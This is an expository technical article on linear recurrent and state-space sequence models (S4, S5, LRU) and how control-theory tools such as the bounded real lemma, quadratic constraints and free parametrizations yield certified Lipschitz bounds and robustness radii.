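# Certified state-space and linear recurrent models as alternatives to attention

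## What is a linear recurrent sequence model, and what does it mean to certify one?

A sequence model takes in a series of vectors, one for each time step, and returns another series. The input may be text split into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own vector), a sound recording, or sensor readings. The output may be a guess at the next token, a class label, or a motor command. Most large language models are transformers, which move information along the sequence using attention. Linear recurrent models instead move it using a linear dynamical system, the kind of equation engineers have long used to describe circuits and aircraft. Control theory has exact tools for such systems, some of which can be used to prove a limit on how much a system amplifies a change in its input. Certifying a sequence model means supplying this kind of proof along with the model.

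An attention layer computes a score between each position in a sequence and every earlier one, turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at the scored positions. Any two tokens are therefore directly linked. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, credit these links with sparing transformers the fading training signals that were a problem in older recurrent networks. However, computation and memory grow with the square of the sequence length, so a text twice as long needs four times as much of both.

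The linear recurrent alternative keeps one vector, the state, whose size stays the same however long the sequence gets. At each step the layer mixes the new input into the state and reads an output from it:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + D\,u(t).$$

Here $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $x(t)$ the state and $y(t)$ the output. Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, which then stay the same at every step and for every input. This linear time-invariant system is the *linear core* of the layer. A nonlinear function, often a small neural network, then acts on each $y(t)$ separately, and most designs add the layer's input to the result. A stack of such layers is a state-space model, or SSM.

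The recurrence itself contains nothing nonlinear, and the nonlinear functions between the layers are apparently enough. When Orvieto and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from an ordinary recurrent network and left the rest of the architecture unchanged, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a task of evaluating nested list operations, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on classifying images read in pixel by pixel.

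Linearity also makes the recurrence easy to write out in full. Starting from $x(0)=0$,

$$x(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} A^{j} B\, u(t-1-j),$$

so an old input reaches the present state through a power of $A$, and the older it is, the higher the power. And it makes training fast. One step of the recurrence is a map of the form "multiply by a matrix, then add a vector", and two such maps in a row make a third of the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes 14 rounds for a sequence of 16,384 steps. This is the parallel scan. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, used it to speed up several recurrent architectures by as much as nine times. A recurrence with a nonlinear function inside it has no such shortcut.

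### From S4 to the LRU

The modern line begins with S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. Earlier deep SSMs had performed poorly with a random state matrix and much better with the HiPPO matrix, under which the state holds a compressed record of the whole input history, but using the HiPPO matrix required too much computation to be practical. S4 made the computation practical by splitting the matrix into a part that is easy to diagonalize and a small correction. It was the first model to solve Path-X, a yes-or-no task on sequences of 16,384 steps, with 88% accuracy where every earlier model had done no better than chance.

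S4 runs many small systems side by side, one per input channel. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, replaced them with one system that handles all channels together, and made its state matrix diagonal so that the parallel scan is cheap. Their S5 layer reached 98.5% on Path-X. Both designs start from a differential equation in continuous time and convert it to steps. Orvieto and colleagues dropped the differential equation and the HiPPO matrix, and learned the diagonal entries of the discrete-time $A$ directly. The result, the linear recurrent unit or LRU, scored 94.2% on Path-X and roughly matched S4 and S5 on the rest of the benchmark. Bonassi, Mattsson and Schön, in *From system identification to sequence models*, set the three designs side by side and conclude that almost any random starting point works about as well as HiPPO,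 provided the initial eigenvalues are neither too slow nor too fast. (Later models such as Mamba compute some of the matrices from the current input, which takes them outside the equations above.)

### Stability, gain, Lipschitz bound, contraction

The literature on guarantees uses four notions that are easy to run together, and a model can have one without another.

A linear core is *stable* if, with no input, its state decays to zero from any starting point. This happens exactly when every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1. (An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ such that $A$ merely multiplies some vector by $\lambda$.) In the LRU the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and the layer computes each one as

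$$\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta),$$

where $\nu$ and $\theta$ are ordinary trainable numbers. The absolute value is $\exp(-e^{\nu})$, which is below 1 whatever $\nu$ is, so no training step can make the layer unstable.

The *L2 gain* of a model $f$ measures how large its output can be relative to its input, where the size of a sequence $u$ is its energy norm, $\|u\| = \sqrt{\sum_t |u(t)|^2}$. In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) call $\gamma$ an L2 bound for $f$ if $\|f(u)\| \le \gamma \|u\|$ for every input sequence of finite energy, with the state starting at zero. The gain is the smallest such $\gamma$.

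Stability puts no useful limit on the gain. The one-dimensional system $x(t+1) = 0.999\,x(t) + u(t)$ with $y(t) = x(t)$ is stable, but if the input is held at 1, the state climbs towards $1/(1-0.999) = 1000$, which is also the system's gain. The gain can be this large even when the eigenvalue is not near 1. For example, the system $y(t) = 1000\,u(t-1)$ has the same gain, and its only eigenvalue is 0.

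The first case is more worrying because a model with long memory needs eigenvalues close to 1; otherwise the powers of $A$ shrink the contribution of old inputs too quickly. Orvieto and colleagues saw this amplification in practice when the training loss blew up at the start. They showed that with random noise as input, the expected squared size of the state grows by a factor of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$, about 500 in the example. To cancel this growth, they scale the input to each state component by $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ at initialization. This corrects the average case, but it only reduces the worst-case gain in the example from 1000 to about 45, and the gain may not stay there because the scaling factor is trainable. Keeping the gain below a chosen number requires a condition on all four matrices together, and the bounded real lemma of control theory provides one.

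A *Lipschitz bound* compares two inputs with each other, where the gain compares one input with zero. A model has Lipschitz bound $L$ if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. Control theorists also call this an incremental L2 gain bound. For a linear core the two notions coincide, because the difference between two outputs is just the output for the difference of the inputs. With nonlinear functions they can come apart completely. Let a layer with no memory compute $y = u\sin(u)$ at each step. Since $|\sin(u)|\le 1$, the output is never larger than the input, and the gain is 1. Now compare the inputs $u = 100\pi$ and $u = 100\pi + 0.01$. The first gives 0 and the second about 3.14, so a change of 0.01 has grown 314 times. At $1000\pi$ it grows more than 3,000 times, and there is no ceiling. An engineer who wants to know whether the output stays at a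 reasonable size can use the gain. For anyone who fears a small tampering with a large, legitimate input, it is nearly worthless, since it permits two almost identical inputs to have entirely different outputs.

*Contraction*, finally, concerns the starting state. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, call a model contracting, with rate $\alpha < 1$ and overshoot $K$, if any two runs with the same input satisfy

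$$|x^a(t) - x^b(t)| \le K\alpha^t\,|x^a(0) - x^b(0)|.$$

In a linear core, contraction is equivalent to stability, because the gap between two runs with the same input obeys the recurrence with the input removed. In a nonlinear recurrence, contraction is a stronger condition than keeping the state bounded. The state of the system $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + u(t))$ always stays between −1 and 1, but with zero input, a run that starts above zero settles near 0.96 and one that starts below zero settles near −0.96, so the two never converge. A contracting model can still be sensitive to its inputs. For example, the system with eigenvalue 0.999 contracts but has a gain of 1000. This is why Barbara and colleagues ask for both contraction and a Lipschitz bound.

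### What a certificate adds to a test

Suppose a team attacks a classifier with ten thousand slightly altered inputs and the predicted class never changes. Infinitely many other inputs remain untested, and a better attack may find one that changes the prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that many of the defences for image classifiers accepted at one leading conference that year were found to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

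A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every input in a stated set. For a classifier, it is usually a radius $r$ such that no change to a given input smaller than $r$ can alter the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that being robust and being certifiable are independent. A network can be very hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, while a linear classifier lets anyone compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, even though that distance may be tiny. The paper also stresses that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong on an input is guaranteed to stay confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

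Getting a certificate by exhaustively searching a common network's behaviour around an input is an NP-complete problem, so the known methods are impractical for networks of any useful size. Brau and colleagues note that with a known Lipschitz bound, the certificate takes one ordinary run of the model.

### The certified radius

The derivation is short. Let a classifier compute a vector of scores $F(u)$, one per class, and predict the class with the highest score. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $F$. Call the winning class $i$ and let $j$ be any rival. The lead of $i$ over $j$ is $F_i(u) - F_j(u)$, which one can write as the inner product of $F(u)$ with a vector that has $1$ in place $i$, $-1$ in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, the score vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz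 inequality the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. Let the margin $M$ be the lead over the strongest rival. Then the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. The $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the output changes only by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts.

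If the scores are 4.1, 1.3 and 0.6 and the Lipschitz bound is 2, the margin is 2.8 and the certified radius is $2.8/(2\sqrt2) \approx 0.99$. For a sequence model, the norm covers all time steps together, so a perturbation of this size could change a single step by 0.99 or each of 100 steps by about 0.1. With a Lipschitz bound of 40, the certified radius for the same scores is only 0.05.

A large margin on its own is therefore no evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz bound 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

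The formula works with any valid $L$, but a loose bound certifies a much smaller radius than a tight one would. The easy way to bound a whole network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this for an ordinary network and got a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The gap between a certified bound and the true worst case is called its *conservatism*. Overstating the radius is worse, because it voids the guarantee. This can happen through rounding, since the theorem assumes real numbers and the program that applies it uses rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed certifier certified 98.42% of a set of test digits as safe at a radius within which there were many adversarial examples.

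### Text needs one more step

Everything so far assumes that an attacker can change the input by a small amount, which makes sense for a sensor reading or a pixel. Text is discrete, so the attacker instead swaps one token for another, and "distance at most $r$" has no meaning until we define the distance between two tokens.

The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token, so we can measure the distance between two tokens as the distance between their embeddings. Replacing one token changes the sequence at one position by that distance. If $d$ is the largest distance between any two embeddings in the vocabulary, then $k$ substitutions change the sequence by at most $\sqrt{k}\,d$ in the energy norm, and the prediction is safe whenever $\sqrt{k}\,d$ is below the certified radius. With the radius of 0.99 from the example, this certifies up to three substitutions anywhere in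 the text if $d = 0.5$, and none if $d = 1.2$. Shrinking all the embeddings doesn't certify more substitutions, because the later layers must then amplify more to produce the same scores, which raises $L$ in proportion.

Insertions and deletions are harder, because adding one token at the front shifts every later token by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, handled this for convolutional text classifiers that read single characters. They measured the difference between two sequences with a distance that allows gaps in the alignment, and bounded each layer with respect to that distance. On a collection of news texts, their method certified a correct prediction against any one-character edit for 38.80% of examples, and against any two edits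 for 13.93%.

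## Why can the linear part be certified exactly?

A Lipschitz bound twice as large as necessary halves the certified radius. For a linear core, this loss can be avoided because a computer can find the smallest valid bound to any accuracy. That bound is the core's L2 gain, which equals the peak of its frequency response.

### The peak of the frequency response

Let the input be a pure oscillation, $u(t) = e^{i\omega t}u_0$. Once the start-up effects have died out, the output of a stable core is an oscillation at the same frequency, $y(t) = G(e^{i\omega})\,e^{i\omega t}u_0$, with

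$$G(e^{i\omega}) = D + C\,(e^{i\omega}I - A)^{-1}B.$$

(Putting $x(t) = e^{i\omega t}x_0$ into the recurrence gives $e^{i\omega}x_0 = Ax_0 + Bu_0$, and solving for $x_0$ gives the formula.) At each frequency $G$ is an ordinary matrix, and its largest singular value $\bar\sigma$ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The largest stretch over all frequencies is the H-infinity norm:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_{\omega}\ \bar\sigma\big(G(e^{i\omega})\big).$$

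The peak $\|G\|_\infty$ is the L2 gain. Every input of finite energy is a mixture of oscillations, and its energy is the sum of the energies at each frequency (Parseval's theorem). A linear core moves no energy between frequencies and multiplies the energy at frequency $\omega$ by at most $\bar\sigma^2$, so the output energy is at most $\|G\|_\infty^2$ times the input energy. This bound is tight because an input that oscillates at the worst frequency for a very long time and then stops has almost all its energy near that frequency, which brings the ratio of output to input norm arbitrarily close to the peak. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) defines the H-infinity norm directly as the largest ratio of output to input energy norm.

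With a diagonal $A$ the frequency response splits into one term per state:

$$G(e^{i\omega}) = D + \sum_i \frac{C_i B_i}{e^{i\omega} - \lambda_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the $i$-th column of $C$ and $B_i$ the $i$-th row of $B$. Inverting $e^{i\omega}I - A$ then takes one division per state. For a dense $A$ the work grows with the cube of the number of states, which for 256 states means some 17 million operations at every frequency. The diagonal form gives up almost nothing in return, because an arbitrarily small change makes any matrix diagonalizable, and rewriting the state in new coordinates leaves the outputs, and so the gain, as they were. Running the model gets cheaper too. In one image task Orvieto and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks about eight times faster than a dense nonlinear one.

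Each term's peak also has an explicit formula. The point on the unit circle nearest to $\lambda_i$ is at distance $1-|\lambda_i|$, so the peak is $\|C_iB_i\|/(1-|\lambda_i|)$. In *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024) used these peaks to choose which states to remove from trained models. In models with one large system per layer, they removed 33% of the states on average and lost 0.52% accuracy, without retraining.

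Adding up the peaks gives a valid bound for the whole core, but often a loose one. For example, suppose the output is the difference of two modes driven by the same input, with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98. Their peaks are 100 and 50, which add up to 150, but the two responses partly cancel and the true gain is 50. Gwak and colleagues instead add the squares of the peaks to bound the energy lost when several states are removed at once. This can underestimate the loss, because two identical modes produce twice the output of one and so four times the energy, while the sum of squares only doubles.

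### The bounded real lemma

One could look for the peak by evaluating $G$ on a grid of frequencies, but that yields only a lower bound, because a narrow peak can hide between grid points. For a mode whose eigenvalue has absolute value 0.999 and whose true peak is 1,000, a grid of 1,000 frequencies between 0 and $\pi$ may show no more than about 540. The bounded real lemma does away with the grid. A core is stable and has gain below $\gamma$ exactly when some symmetric positive definite matrix $P$ satisfies

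$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P + C^\top C & A^\top P B + C^\top D\\ B^\top P A + D^\top C & B^\top P B + D^\top D - \gamma^2 I\end{bmatrix} \prec 0,$$

where $\prec 0$ means negative definite. (Massai and colleagues state the lemma for gains up to and including $\gamma$, which is very slightly too generous. A core that copies its input has gain 1, and it meets the condition for every $\gamma$ above 1 but not for $\gamma = 1$.)

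For a given core, the entries depend linearly on the unknowns $P$ and $\gamma^2$, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Its solutions form a convex set, so standard solvers can find the smallest $\gamma$ without getting stuck in a local minimum. During training, $A$ and $B$ are also unknown, and products such as $A^\top PA$ make the problem nonlinear. Free parametrizations avoid this difficulty.

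The proof that such a $P$ guarantees the gain takes a few lines. Think of $V(x) = x^\top P x$ as energy stored in the state. Multiply the matrix by the vector $(x(t), u(t))$ from both sides and use $x(t+1) = Ax(t)+Bu(t)$ and $y(t) = Cx(t)+Du(t)$. The result is

$$V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t)) \le \gamma^2|u(t)|^2 - |y(t)|^2.$$

In one step, the store grows by no more than the input brings in, less what the output takes out. Now add up these inequalities from step 0 to step $T-1$, starting from $x(0)=0$. The storage terms cancel in pairs, except for the last:

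$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |y(t)|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |u(t)|^2 - V(x(T)) \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |u(t)|^2.$$

This holds for every $T$, so one matrix $P$ covers sequences of all lengths. If the initial state is not zero, the right-hand side grows by the initial stored energy $V(x(0))$. $P$ also proves stability, because with no input the stored energy falls at every step until the state is zero. The control theorist Jan Willems introduced the concept of dissipative systems, which have a stored energy of this kind. *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021) presents the bounded real lemma as the case of his theory where the supply is $\gamma^2|u|^2 - |y|^2$, up to sign.

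It is less obvious why a quadratic store must exist whenever the gain is small enough. The proof builds one. For each state $x$, let $S(x)$ be the largest net amount $\sum(|y|^2 - \gamma^2|u|^2)$ that anyone could extract by starting there, choosing the inputs freely and stopping at any time. Suppose the gain is at most $\gamma$. From rest, nobody can extract anything, so $S(0)=0$. From a state that some input can reach from rest, the extractable amount is finite, since it can't exceed the net supply spent on getting there. And because one way to extract energy is to run a single step and then continue as well as possible,

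$$S(x(t)) \ge |y(t)|^2 - \gamma^2|u(t)|^2 + S(x(t+1)),$$

which is the storage inequality again, with $S$ in place of $V$. The last ingredient is linearity. The amount to maximize is quadratic in the starting state and the inputs, and maximizing a quadratic expression over some of its variables leaves a quadratic expression in the others. So $S(x) = x^\top P x$ for some $P$, and this $P$ solves the matrix inequality.

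*Standard versus Bounded Real Lemma with infinite-dimensional state space II* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2018) sets out the conditions. The argument above proves the version with "at most $\gamma$" and a non-strict inequality. It requires that inputs can reach every state and that every nonzero state eventually affects the output. Otherwise $S$ may be infinite, or zero at a nonzero state. The strict version requires only that $A$ be stable. Its proof adds tiny extra inputs and outputs to the system so that every state can be reached and every nonzero state affects the output, while the gain stays below $\gamma$.

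For a linear core, failure to find a matrix $P$ means that the gain is too large. In a nonlinear recurrence, the search for $P$ can fail even when the bound is true, because the largest extractable amount need not be quadratic.

### One mode, three scalings

The smallest example has one state, $x(t+1) = \lambda x(t) + b\,u(t)$ with $y(t) = x(t)$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its frequency response is $b/(e^{i\omega}-\lambda)$, which peaks at frequency zero, so the gain is $b/(1-\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.99$ and $b = 1$ that is 100, and $P = 100$ proves it. With $V(x) = 100x^2$, multiplying out gives

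$$V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t)) + y(t)^2 - 100^2 u(t)^2 = -0.99\,\big(x(t) - 100\,u(t)\big)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the gain is at most 100. The right-hand side is zero when $x = 100u$, which is where the state settles under a constant input. A constant input is the worst case.

A constant input takes many steps to approach the gain of 100, however. Over 100 steps, the output is only about 41 times the size of the input, and over 1,000 steps it is about 92 times. The figure of 100 is exact for sequences of unlimited length but somewhat too high for short ones.

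The choice of $b$ matters a great deal. The last column of the table gives the typical size of the state when the input is white noise (independent random values of variance 1).

| $\lambda$ | Input scaling $b$ | L2 gain | Typical response to white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1$ | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2} \approx 0.141$ | 14.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | $1-\lambda = 0.01$ | 1 | 0.07 |
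| 0.999 | $1$ | 1,000 | 22.4 |
| 0.999 | $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2} \approx 0.045$ | 44.7 | 1 |
| 0.999 | $1-\lambda = 0.001$ | 1 | 0.02 |

The square-root scaling is the LRU's normalization, which sets the variance of the state to 1 when the input is white noise. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so this variance is the average of $|G|^2$ over the whole curve. The gain depends on the curve's peak, which is so narrow that it can be very high while the average stays at 1. After normalization, the gain is $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

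Orvieto and colleagues state their growth formula for constant inputs as well as for white noise. The formula is consistent with the 14.1 in the table because it averages over eigenvalues whose angles are spread evenly around the circle, and only a few of those modes peak near frequency zero. For Path-X, they had to start with angles between 0 and $\pi/10$. The averaging then helps much less, and for eigenvalues of absolute value 0.999, the mean squared response to a constant input is about ten times what the normalization cancels.

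Bonassi and colleagues mention $1-|\lambda|$ as an alternative scaling. (They say the LRU's scaling normalizes the "ℓ2 gain", but they mean the energy of the response to a single pulse, which is different from the L2 gain.) The alternative gives each mode a gain of 1, whatever its eigenvalue. But when $\lambda = 0.999$, an input of size 1 adds only 0.001 to the state, so guaranteeing the gain can weaken the model's memory.

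So stability alone doesn't give an LRU a useful gain bound, though we can use the lemma to compute its gain after training. Freezing the normalization wouldn't change this, because training could still push $|\lambda|$ towards 1 and enlarge $B$ and $C$. Orvieto and colleagues tried resetting the normalization to $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ at every training step, and the models performed about as well, but this fixes the noise response without limiting the peak gain. Scaling by $1-|\lambda|$ would bound the gain of each mode, but not of the layer, which sums hundreds of modes with trainable weights.

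### Adding the activation function

A layer also contains a nonlinear function, and exact formulas for a linear system followed by tanh are hopeless. A quadratic constraint keeps just enough information about the function to continue the proof. Suppose an activation $\sigma$ acts on each component separately and its slope always lies between 0 and 1, as *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes for ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), tanh and the sigmoid. Compare two inputs to one neuron that differ by $\Delta v$, and let $\Delta y$ be the difference in output. Then $\Delta y$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v$, so $\Delta y$ and $\Delta v - \Delta y$ never have opposite signs, and

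$$\Delta y\,(\Delta v - \Delta y) \ge 0.$$

For a whole layer of neurons, multiply each neuron's inequality by a positive weight and add them up. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) does this with a diagonal matrix of weights, here called $S$, and the sum is $\Delta y^\top S(\Delta v - \Delta y) \ge 0$. *LipKernel* (2024) writes the same constraint as

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta y\end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & S\\ S & -2S\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta y\end{bmatrix} \ge 0.$$

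The weights must stay on the diagonal because terms that couple pairs of neurons fail for differences between two runs. The 2019 work introduced such terms, reasoning that all the neurons use the same activation function. But if one ReLU neuron has a positive input and another has a very negative input, raising both inputs by 1 raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The input changes then differ by 0 and the output changes differ by 1, so no slope between 0 and 1 can relate the two differences.

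Now let the layer be $x(t+1) = Ax(t)+Bu(t)$, $v(t) = Cx(t)+Du(t)$, $y(t) = \sigma(v(t))$, and compare two runs that start at zero. A Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ follows, by the same summation as before, if the stored energy of the difference satisfies

$$V(\Delta x(t+1)) - V(\Delta x(t)) \le \gamma^2|\Delta u(t)|^2 - |\Delta y(t)|^2.$$

This needs to hold only for output changes that the activation can produce. It is therefore enough that the left side minus the right side, plus the nonnegative quantity $2\Delta y^\top S(\Delta v - \Delta y)$, is at most zero for all $\Delta x$, $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ whatever. Writing out this quadratic expression gives a single condition:

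$$\begin{bmatrix} P - A^\top PA & -A^\top PB & -C^\top S\\ -B^\top PA & \gamma^2 I - B^\top PB & -D^\top S\\ -SC & -SD & 2S - I\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The unknowns $P$, $S$ and $\gamma^2$ again enter linearly, so this is an LMI for the whole layer, including the activation. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) builds its certified architecture on a slightly more general form, in which other weightings may replace $\gamma^2I$ and $I$.

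Eliminating $\Delta y$ from the condition by a Schur complement (the matrix version of completing the square) gives the bounded real lemma again, with $C^\top C$ replaced by $C^\top WC$ and likewise for $D$, where $W = S(2S-I)^{-1}S$. Each diagonal entry of $W$ is $s^2/(2s-1)$, which has its minimum of 1 at $s=1$, so the best choice is $S = I$, and the certified bound for the layer is the gain of its linear core. This bound is exact for tanh. Because tanh has slope 1 at zero, the layer behaves like its linear core for very small inputs, and a scaled-down copy of the core's worst input comes arbitrarily close to the bound. For the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, the bound is four times too large unless the constraint uses 1/4 as the maximum slope.

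For a single layer, this bound follows more simply from the fact that the activation never enlarges a difference. But *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that ReLU satisfies a stronger condition than being 1-Lipschitz, and this helps once something follows the activation. Consider $y = u + \sigma(-u)$, a skip connection around a trivial linear map. If we know only that $\sigma$ never enlarges a difference, both terms could move in the same direction, so the bound is 2. The slope constraint, which keeps the slope of $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, rules this out. It means that $\sigma(-u)$ can only move in the opposite direction to $u$, and by no more than $u$ does, so the bound drops to 1. This tightening matters most in chains of layers.

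Some popular nonlinear functions don't satisfy the constraint. The slope of Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1, so it needs a version of the constraint with different limits. The LRU's block uses a gated linear unit, which multiplies one linear function of its input by the sigmoid of another. The slope of this unit generally has no upper limit, so no certificate can cover it for all inputs. L2RU instead uses nonlinear functions with a prescribed Lipschitz bound.

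### A linear system and a "troublemaking" part

The layer's LMI is a small instance of a general method. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997) splits a system into a linear part and a remainder that may be nonlinear, time-varying or uncertain. An earlier report, *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995), calls the remainder the "troublemaking" part. The linear part keeps its exact equations, while quadratic inequalities, summed or integrated over time, describe the remainder. One then searches for weights under which these inequalities and the linear equations together prove the desired property. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, of which the bounded real lemma is a special case, turns that search into an LMI.

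State-space models are already split in this way. In *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*, Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023) observe that each layer is a Wiener model, the control engineering term for linear dynamics followed by a memoryless nonlinear function, and that a deep SSM is a series of them. Engineers had long fitted Wiener models to data, but only singly or in parallel. The paper also proves that if every layer's linear dynamics are stable and every activation is Lipschitz, the effect of the network's initial state fades over time and a bounded input change has a bounded effect. The result does not give a numerical value for that bound, which a certified radius requires.

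An ordinary recurrent network also fits the scheme, but its activation feeds back into the linear part and can destabilize it. In an SSM layer, the signal passes once through the linear core and then through the activation. The slope constraint also holds at every step, so the stored-energy argument applies without modification. Megretski and Rantzer's theorem also allows constraints that hold only over an infinite time span, and its original proof relies on operator theory. Seiler, Packard and Balas connect the theorem to stored energy in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*.

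The tightness of the result depends on how well the inequalities describe the troublesome part. In their 1995 report, Megretski and Rantzer analyze a feedback loop containing a saturation, a function that leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. Its slope is between 0 and 1, like an activation's. Using the same $2\times2$ matrix as the slope constraint for one neuron, with $S = 1$, they could prove the loop stable for feedback strengths up to 8.12. A further inequality raised the limit to 8.90. When they also used the fact that saturation is increasing and symmetric about zero, they proved the loop stable at every positive strength. The linear part was the same each time, so the earlier limits came entirely from describing the saturation too loosely.

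## How can training keep the gain below a chosen bound?

The bounded real lemma determines whether a finished core has gain below $\gamma$. But training changes the matrices thousands of times, and a core that passes the test before one update may fail it afterwards. *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) distinguishes between analysing an existing convolutional network and training one to satisfy a bound chosen beforehand. The second task is harder, and people have tried several methods.

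The easiest method is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows once the gain $g$ exceeds the bound $\gamma$, for example $\rho\,(g-\gamma)^2$. Suppose that each extra unit of gain lowers the original loss by $s$. Training then settles where the two effects cancel, at $g = \gamma + s/(2\rho)$. A larger $\rho$ brings the gain closer to $\gamma$, but the gain stays above $\gamma$ for every finite $\rho$, so someone still has to compute it after training and accept the resulting value.

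Projection corrects the weights after each step by moving them to the nearest point that satisfies the bound. The trouble is the shape of the allowed set. Even the stable matrices don't form a convex set:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5. Finding the nearest allowed point in such a set is a hard problem in its own right. A cruder correction multiplies $C$ and $D$ by $\gamma/g$ whenever $g$ is too large. This does restore the bound, but it requires computing the exact gain at every training step.

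One can also treat $P$ as an unknown alongside the weights and require the matrix inequality to hold throughout training. For a core with 256 states, $P$ alone adds 32,896 unknowns, and the inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns. In *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) say they avoid explicit constraints because of the overhead.

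### Free and complete parametrizations

Their alternative is a change of variables. The optimizer adjusts ordinary numbers that may take any value, and a formula turns those numbers into weights that always satisfy the bound. The LRU already does this for stability, through its formula for the eigenvalues. For a core with one state and no direct term, the same trick handles the gain. The gain is $|cb|/(1-|\lambda|)$, so it is enough to set

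$$cb = \gamma\,(1-|\lambda|)\tanh(w)$$

with $w$ trainable. Whatever value $w$ takes, the gain is below $\gamma$. Gradients pass through the formula like through any other part of the network, so standard training software needs no changes.

Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) give exact definitions of free and complete parametrizations in *Free Parametrization of L2-bounded State Space Models*. A parametrization is *free* if its formula is defined and differentiable for all values of the trainable parameters, except perhaps on a set of measure zero, and the weights it produces always satisfy the bound. It is *complete* if it can produce all weights that satisfy the bound, again up to a set of measure zero. They allow these exceptions because training from a random starting point with slightly noisy updates has probability zero of landing on one, and because the formula can come arbitrarily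 close to any weights it misses.

For fixed $\lambda$, the one-state formula is complete because $\tanh$ takes every value between −1 and 1. If we used the sigmoid instead, every result would still satisfy the bound, but training could never make $cb$ negative because the sigmoid is always positive. A free parametrization can therefore guarantee the bound while excluding half of the useful models. Even when a parametrization is complete, gradient descent may fail to reach some of the models it can represent.

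### A block matrix of norm 1

With more than one state, the simplest construction collects all four matrices of the core into one:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} A & B\\ C & D\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} x(t+1)\\ y(t)\end{bmatrix} = M \begin{bmatrix} x(t)\\ u(t)\end{bmatrix}.$$

One step of the core is a multiplication by $M$. If the spectral norm of $M$ (its largest singular value) is at most 1, this multiplication never lengthens a vector, so

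$$|x(t+1)|^2 + |y(t)|^2 \le |x(t)|^2 + |u(t)|^2.$$

Summing over all steps from $x(0)=0$ cancels the intermediate states, as before, so the output energy never exceeds the input energy and the gain is at most 1. Multiplying $C$ and $D$ by $\gamma$ changes this bound to $\gamma$. The norm condition allows $A$ to have eigenvalues on the unit circle, but $M$ would lengthen some vector if their modes were connected to the input or the output, so these modes are disconnected from both and stay at zero when $x(0)=0$.

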